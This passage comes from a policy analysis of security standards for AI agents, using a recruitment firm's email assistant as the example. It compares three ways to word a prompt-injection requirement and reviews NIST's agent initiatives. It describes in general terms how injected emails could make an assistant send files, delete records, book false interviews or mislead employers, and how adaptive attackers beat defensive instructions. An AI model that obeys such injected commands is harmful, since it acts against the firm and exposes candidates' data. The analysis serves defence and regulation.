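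The number of approval requests also matters. A recruiter may read three requests a day but will start clicking "approve" automatically if there are 200. A standard that required approval for every action would probably give less protection than one that required it only for the few actions that nobody can undo.

### One requirement in three versions

The wording below is invented for the recruitment firm's email assistant.

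| Requirement | Can the firm meet it? | Can an assessor check it? |
|---|---|---|
| "The provider shall prevent prompt injection." | No | Only by finding an attack that works |
| "The provider shall take appropriate measures against prompt injection." | Yes, with almost any measure | No |
| "An agent that reads outside messages shall be unable to send files or delete records without an employee's approval of that action. Before release, after every change of model and every 90 days, the provider shall run the attacks in Annex D on the whole system. If any attack causes such an action without approval, the provider shall suspend the agent until it has fixed the fault. The committee shall revise Annex D every six months." | Yes | Yes, from the permissions, the approval records and the test reports |

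Every firm is in breach of the first version from the day it launches its product. An authority would have to ignore the rule or enforce it selectively, and honest firms would have a reason not to look for attacks.

The second version resembles Article 15 of the EU's AI Act. The firm could add a sentence to the model's instructions telling it to ignore commands in emails, and call that appropriate. An assessor who disagreed could cite nothing in the text against it.

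The third version can set a limit of zero because it covers only actions that ordinary software blocks, not everything the model might write. An assessor with no knowledge of AI can check the blocking in a few minutes by trying to send a file from the assistant's account without approval. The attacks in Annex D then test for routes that the designers overlooked, such as a calendar invitation that can carry an attachment.

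The firm has to repeat the test after a change of model because defences don't transfer reliably. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) found that defensive instructions cut an attack's success rate from 100% to 1% on GPT-4.1-mini and to zero on three other models, but concluded that developers must check each model separately. An adaptive attacker then got past the best such defence on GPT-4.1-mini within 50 attempts. That particular attack later stopped working, for reasons the researchers could not identify, so an old test result can overstate or understate the risk.

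The review date is meant to ensure that the committee revises Annex D. If it didn't, firms would keep passing a test that serious attackers had learned to beat, much like the static tests that made the 12 defences look effective.

Under the third version, an attacker could still have the assistant book a false interview or give an employer a misleading summary, since neither needs approval. A committee could require firms to measure and publish how often this happens without setting a limit yet. The committee should also specify how many scenarios to test. If none of 100 scenarios fails, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, and it takes about 300 clean results to lower that figure to 1%. Logs would also help firms notice attacks. David C notes that attackers usually need several tries, so a series of failed actions by the assistant may be an early warning.

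### NIST's work on agents

In January, NIST's CAISI (2026), now CAISSI, requested information on how to measure and improve the security of AI agents. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) published the results in May in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*. Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new threats, that security worries are holding back adoption, and that established security practices need adapting. They wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help companies share information, and promote standards.

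NIST launched its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) in February. It supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on identity and security tests. NIST's own contribution will be voluntary guidelines, so the initiative will not produce binding rules by itself.

The most developed part concerns identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper, proposed a project on how organisations should identify agents and decide what they may do. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second in a series of blog posts, continued the work in October. A separate identity, which NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile also suggests, would let the recruitment firm give its assistant fewer permissions than a recruiter has. It wouldn't stop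 an injection by itself, because a hijacked assistant is still logged in under its own identity.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They include monitoring for unexpected activity, shutting it down, and strengthening containment before restarting. However, the practices focus on agents that misbehave without anyone instructing them to. The definition of a "control incident" excludes actions that an adversary directed, so a successful prompt injection would not count as one.

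NIST also has a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents out for comment and plans a control overlay for agents. None of this work seems to have produced a finished standard for agents by December 2026. Eleven months is a short time for a standards project, but companies have kept releasing agents in the meantime.

### Waiting or setting rules now

There is a strong case for waiting when a rule would name a particular defence. In early 2025, a committee might reasonably have required developers to repeat the user's request after any untrusted text, because published tests showed that this worked. By October, the standard would have required a defence that adaptive attackers beat more than 95% of the time, and amending it could have taken years. Firms would have kept paying for the defence, and their customers would have believed they were safer than they were.

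Cost is another reason for caution. A key question in the Technology Policy Institute's review of the comments sent to NIST, *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), is whether security rules would affect the economics of AI. A large company can afford to run adaptive attacks every 90 days, but a start-up might not be able to unless a public body provided the test.

The history of SQL injection is one reason to act now on prompt injection. SQL injection dates from the 1990s, but David C writes that attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. Safer defaults became common only after a decade of breaches. Companies are now building language models into most kinds of software, and giving an agent narrow permissions at the start is easier than taking broad ones away once customers rely on them.

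There is also demand for rules of this kind. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among AI security priorities, and specifications for top-tier red-teaming second in cost-effectiveness. The red-teaming ranking deserves some caution because some of the authors have commercial interests. The responses to NIST also weaken the economic argument for delay, because if security worries are keeping customers away, a credible standard could increase sales.

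On balance, committees should wait before setting a permanent resistance rate or prescribing how a model must recognise an attack. They have little reason to delay requirements for permissions, approval and repeated testing, which don't depend on solving prompt injection and would still be useful if someone solved it. Some products will not work within such limits, such as an assistant that needs both free access to a company's files and permission to act on any email it receives. A standard could then require the provider not to use a language model for that job, which David C only suggests.
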